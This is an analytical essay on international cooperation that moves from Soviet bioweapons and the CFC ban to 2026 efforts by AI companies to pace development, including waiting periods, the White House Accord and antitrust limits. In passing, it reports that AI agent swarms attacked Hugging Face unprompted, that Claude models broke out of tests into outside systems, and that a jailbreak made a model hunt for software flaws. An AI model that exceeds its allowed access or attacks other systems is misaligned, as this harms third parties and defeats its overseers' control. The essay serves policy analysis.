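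In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence did not believe them, but some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map of the Sverdlovsk cases, which showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

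Historians disagree about why the Soviet government broke a treaty it had just signed. Some participants in the Soviet programme recalled that their superiors never believed the United States had ended its own. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American counter-intelligence had encouraged this mistake by using double agents to pass on false reports of secret American work. Other accounts emphasise ambitious Soviet biologists, who promised the army new weapons to get money for their neglected field. If Garthoff is right, inspections in the United States might have helped as much as inspections in the Soviet Union, by showing Soviet leaders that the American programme was over.

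Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and would expose drug companies' secrets. The convention still has no inspectors. Most members seem to have complied anyway, and the best explanation is that they gave up very little by doing so. Such a ban holds back countries with little interest in the weapon, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted biological weapons.

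### CFCs and the companies that made them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that do not burn. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from most ultraviolet light.

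About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont fought regulation for years, although it promised in 1975 to stop production if scientists showed that CFCs endangered health. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. The following year DuPont announced that it would support international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over populated areas, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

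DuPont could not profitably have switched from CFCs on its own, because its substitutes would cost several times as much and customers would have bought CFCs from its rivals. It had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped when regulation began to seem unlikely. If every producer faced a limit, customers would need substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

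For these reasons, the researchers James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont changed its position largely for profit. Others give more weight to the evidence about ozone and the fear of lawsuits, and note that DuPont could not be sure in 1986 that its substitutes would succeed. Edward Parson, a historian of the negotiations, argues that industry found most substitutes after governments had set limits, contrary to the common belief that the treaty was possible because substitutes were ready. He adds that the substitutes turned out to be cheaper and better than companies had predicted. For example, electronics firms that used CFCs to clean circuit boards found ways to avoid the cleaning.

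### How the Montreal Protocol brought in the rest

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, governments agreed to a complete phase-out, which they later brought forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

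The United States had a strong reason to act even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075. The agency put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancers, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. These figures depend heavily on the value the agency put on future lives, but even a big error would not have made the costs exceed the benefits. The United States would have done better by stopping whether or not others did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

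Other countries had less to gain, and producers could have moved to any country that stayed out. The Protocol therefore banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Barrett thought this trade penalty could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A country that wanted to keep using CFCs without joining would have had to make its own and do without the largest export markets.

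China and India objected that rich countries had caused the damage and would now sell them the expensive substitutes. In 1990 the Protocol's members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and members promised $80 million more if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved several billion dollars' worth of projects, and every country has ratified the Protocol.

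Scholars disagree about whether the penalties or the payments did more to bring countries into the treaty. The effects are hard to separate because both measures arrived within a few years of each other. For poor countries with small markets, the threat to trade may have been enough. The money probably mattered more to China and India, whose markets were large enough to support their own producers.

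Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, and the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since the late 1990s. According to a 2022 UN assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In a NASA simulation in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

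The small number of producers made the first agreement easier to negotiate and police. But the agreement would have achieved little if the chemicals had been as hard to replace as fossil fuels. Giving them up cost little, and the cost fell further once companies knew they all had to stop.

### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

A small factory can make CFCs, because the chemistry is old and other industries use the ingredients legally. After large producers such as DuPont left the market, a small one could sell CFCs for less than the legal substitutes.

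Countries were supposed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily faster. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by half since 2012 and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the new source was in the north, and measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

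The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas using measurements from an island in South Korea and another in Japan, which showed spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain parts of China. They ran weather models backwards and found that about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

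China's government raided factories, destroyed illegal stocks and promised to build its own monitoring stations. In 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2018, roughly back to their level before the increase. If the illegal production has ended, it will have delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

The CFC-11 breach took about six years to discover, then little more than a year to stop. China had accepted the ban, received money to comply with it and had no national interest in protecting the savings of a few foam makers, so exposing the breach was enough to end it. Scientists could also detect it without permission to enter China, whereas nobody could reliably detect Soviet biological weapons factories from outside the country. Some nuclear work also leaves evidence in the air. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet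 bomb within days of the test, but by then the Soviet Union had already built a working bomb. CFC-11 does its damage slowly enough that discovering a breach late is still useful.

The monitoring had gaps even for CFC-11. Eastern China accounted for roughly half or more of the global increase, and the researchers could not locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other likely sources in Asia, Africa and South America.

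## The attempt by leading AI companies to slow down

China had already accepted the ban on CFC-11, and scientists in another country could detect illegal emissions. The companies that tried to slow down AI in 2026 had no treaty and no comparable way to check on one another. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but none of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

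In January 2026 two of the laboratories' leaders, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, spoke in favour of a pause that included every competitor. Neither risked much by saying so, because nobody could show that all their competitors had stopped.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government caused the first interruption of the year on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

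The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that let people use Fable 5 to look for security flaws in software. The company watched a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example of a rival with the same weakness.

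The government relented at the end of the month, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Customers had gone without the two models for about 19 days, but they could still use Anthropic's older models or its rivals' models, which the order left on sale. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the order removed very little dangerous capability from the market.

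It also restricted the use of AI rather than its development. Anthropic still had both models, although its foreign researchers could not work with them, so the episode is weak evidence of how much a pause would delay frontier AI development. It is better evidence of what a government can do, since a single letter from Washington took one of the world's most capable AI models away from customers everywhere. Amodei later called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

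### What the employees asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The statement says their companies believe they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. It also says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

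The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, since neither the technical means nor the institutions existed. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The request was modest, which helps explain why people from rival companies could all sign it.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, common knowledge can determine whether the players cooperate. Ten laboratories might each privately want to stop but carry on because each thinks the other nine want to race, a mistake that a public list of names corrects.

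But the signatories spoke for themselves rather than their companies, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop on its own. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Two short slowdowns and a longer proposal

That same month, an accident at OpenAI made the subject more urgent. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without being asked to. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI responded by adding security controls and pausing training for two weeks. Around the beginning of September, Anthropic announced temporary changes to its own pace.

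Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step. But he thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent accidents, and he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". When a company in a race pauses after an accident, it decides for itself when to start again, so its rivals can't plan around the pause or be sure that it is real.

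Amodei offered a more general plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. One was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could hijack enough computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

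Amodei's version of pacing requires outsiders to confirm that companies are taking enough time to make each model safe. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

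Amodei compares the first step to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. This part of the plan responds to the doubts he raised in January about enforcement. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of secret progress, companies have less reason to break an agreement if their rivals would soon find out. But Anthropic's evaluators can only show OpenAI and Google what Anthropic is doing, and Anthropic won't learn what they are doing until they let evaluators in too.

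Axios reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's call, which put the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on record in favour of a slower pace. If all four were sincere, the race among the American leaders was closer to a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if sure the others would, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would keep racing anyway. Their endorsements don't show which it was, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also endorse a slowdown by everyone. A better test is whether they would slow down once sure of the others, and nobody had given them that assurance.

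The US government was less receptive. In August David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. The Chinese government dismissed the September plan as a Cold War script. But when China's president visited that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not slow AI development, but if the two governments ever reached an agreement, each could use it to ask about a suspected breach.

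### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had decided to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to do the same that day.) The signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

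| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Controls inside the company | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use |
| An internal team | Checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company acts on them |

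The first layer includes preventing models from hacking into other systems. Three of the six companies had recently admitted to such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, but for now it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

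None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much of its compute it may use for research. This is why Gan expected the accord to lower the risk without slowing the race. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so only Anthropic's directors would read its audit, and rivals could not use it to check whether Anthropic had slowed down. Nvidia signed the accord, but the controls do not cover the supply of chips.

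The signatories seem to have wanted different things from the document they signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Huang said at the signing that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". That implies companies have little need to give up speed for safety, whereas Amodei's essay argues that they do need to. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down, so it has an obvious interest in whether they do.

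The companies did not act that day as though a slowdown had begun. At its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. While Altman was speaking, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

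### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined legislation and described some steps Anthropic would take without waiting for it. For its next model, the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its *alignment*, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

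As a second step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the period. He hopes this would prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without any human understanding what is happening.

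Anthropic also paused some launches and began working with outside evaluators. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought critics were overlooking another sacrifice by the company, which was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead of OpenAI, launching its next product six weeks late would have given up half that lead. But a delay that loses a company much of its lead can still make very little difference to when a technology arrives.

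### How much time the steps would gain

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. It can still improve its existing models and run smaller experiments, so it loses only the extra speed that the new model would have added. Suppose a company waits *w* days for a model that would make its research *m* times as fast. In that time it does work that would have taken *w*/*m* days with the new model, so it loses

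*w*(1 − 1/*m*) days.

If the new model would have made research 7 percent faster, waiting 42 days for it sets research back by 2.7 days. This simple calculation leaves out much of what is in the Project's model, but it shows how a six-week wait can delay research by less than a week.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and later models should speed up research more. If a model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back seven days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the Project's latest model of the takeoff to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The next table compares their figures with Lifland's.

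| Estimated delay to | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. His figures for the longer wait assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, the delay would be shorter. His estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it lasts throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

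The total delay is longer than a single wait but much shorter than the sum of the waits. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock estimate. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is shorter because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Longer waits also add less delay per day. By their estimates, each day of the waiting period delays superintelligence by 2.6 days on average if the period is 14 days long, and by 2.1 days if it is 60.

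If only Anthropic waits, even these figures may be too high, because a close rival could soon be using a better model for its research than Anthropic lets itself use. This gives Anthropic a good reason to try a short wait alone and to ask for a law before adopting a longer wait.

The same forecasters expect AI to advance quickly. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. If that forecast is right, a delay of two weeks or two months would postpone this, but perhaps not beyond 2027.

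Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day waiting period would provide about a third of a year, far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted. The six weeks before pretraining may still be worth having, because their purpose was to improve security. Anthropic gets the full six weeks to prepare before the new model has any weights to steal, even if AI research as a whole is delayed by only three days.

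### Those who want a longer delay

Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's proposals and thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and he mentions international agreements only briefly in the second essay. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, and the United States is not that far ahead of China. A purely American slowdown could therefore be enough only if Amodei is right.

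The Project would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

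Amodei and the Project also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei would block a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching improvements in safety. His rule would require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to settle disputes about that. The Project prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute is easier to measure, but limiting it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research.

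The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research, but he would have it begin only after the company releases the model to the public. As AdamYedidia explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), Patel considers it riskier to let a model build its successor than to let the public use it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards against ordinary users should trust the model even less with its own research. Patel's rule would also let rivals see how far each company had got, which a secret waiting period would not. But followers could start distilling the new model while its owner was still waiting to use it, so a leader that meant to slow down would lose its lead sooner.

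Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström thinks the driver should stop the car. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do, and that Anthropic's refusal to wait longer unless its rivals do too is therefore indefensible.

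Häggström supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), a position that people worried about AI argued about at length in November. The writer Scott Alexander opposed it, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised his argument. If one company stopped, that would probably gain only months, so the case for SURA rests largely on the hope that governments would respond to such a dramatic warning. Nobody knows how likely they would be to respond, and Anthropic could try this only once.

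Amodei calls the strategy behind the plan a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence too, and that its standards are still far too low to justify this. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence others to improve their safety, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could slow down further than it has without losing all of that influence.

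### Those who distrust the companies

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. The timing was bad for Amodei because Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. Karpf had raised similar doubts about the September essay.

Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this accusation well. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have obeyed every regulation. A company seeking to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But a rich company can afford lawyers, audits and waiting periods more easily than a new one can, so rules that cost Anthropic money could still protect it from competition. This depends on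 details such as the size of company the rules cover, and an exemption for developers far behind the frontier would weaken the accusation considerably.

Sacks and Trump prefer to let the companies police themselves. Other critics think self-policing is the worst feature of the present arrangement. Everything Anthropic announced in November was voluntary, and Anthropic will decide which of its models advance the frontier and have to wait. Its shareholders may grow impatient if a rival takes its customers during a delay. Adler's request for predictable and verifiable pacing applies here too. Outside evaluators can report that the company has broken its commitments, but they can't enforce them.

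Mowshowitz considers liability vital but doubts that it is enough on its own, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. This seems right for the worst accidents. A court can make a company pay for a hacked website, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

### Whether competitors may agree on a pace

Even if the leading American companies all wanted to slow down and trusted one another, agreeing to do so might be illegal. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

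The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pact to train no new models for six months looks much like a limit on output, although a court might weigh its benefits and harm because it is so unusual.

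Safety would be a difficult antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to slow down. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would have to make a very similar argument.

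Antitrust law protects competition in research as well as in sales. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on such devices. AI companies would have a much better motive than the carmakers, but they too would be agreeing to develop a technology more slowly.

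Antitrust law leaves a company free to slow down by itself, even if it hopes that others will follow, so Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait raise little legal difficulty. A public offer to slow down if a rival does is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how it and its only major rival could end a price war. Hassabis and Amodei were far vaguer in January, and they were answering a question. But the law discourages them from making the more precise offer that a stag hunt requires.

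Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, and they can usually agree on safety standards that leave each free to compete. For example, an agreement to admit outside evaluators would probably be legal if it were not used to exclude smaller rivals. Antitrust law therefore most readily allows measures like those in the White House Accord, which do the least to slow development.

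Trump's signature would not protect the companies if they went further. In 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a scheme to raise petrol prices would not excuse the oil companies behind it. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would help, but customers and state governments could still sue and, if they won, recover three times their losses.

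Congress could solve the problem by exempting an agreement on pace from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act is a partial precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the Act is meant to increase production, so a new exemption would be safer for an agreement to slow an industry down.

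An American antitrust exemption would not apply abroad. The European Union's competition rules prohibit agreements that limit "technical development", with exceptions for some that benefit consumers. A law that limited every company to the same pace of development would avoid most of these difficulties, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with one another.
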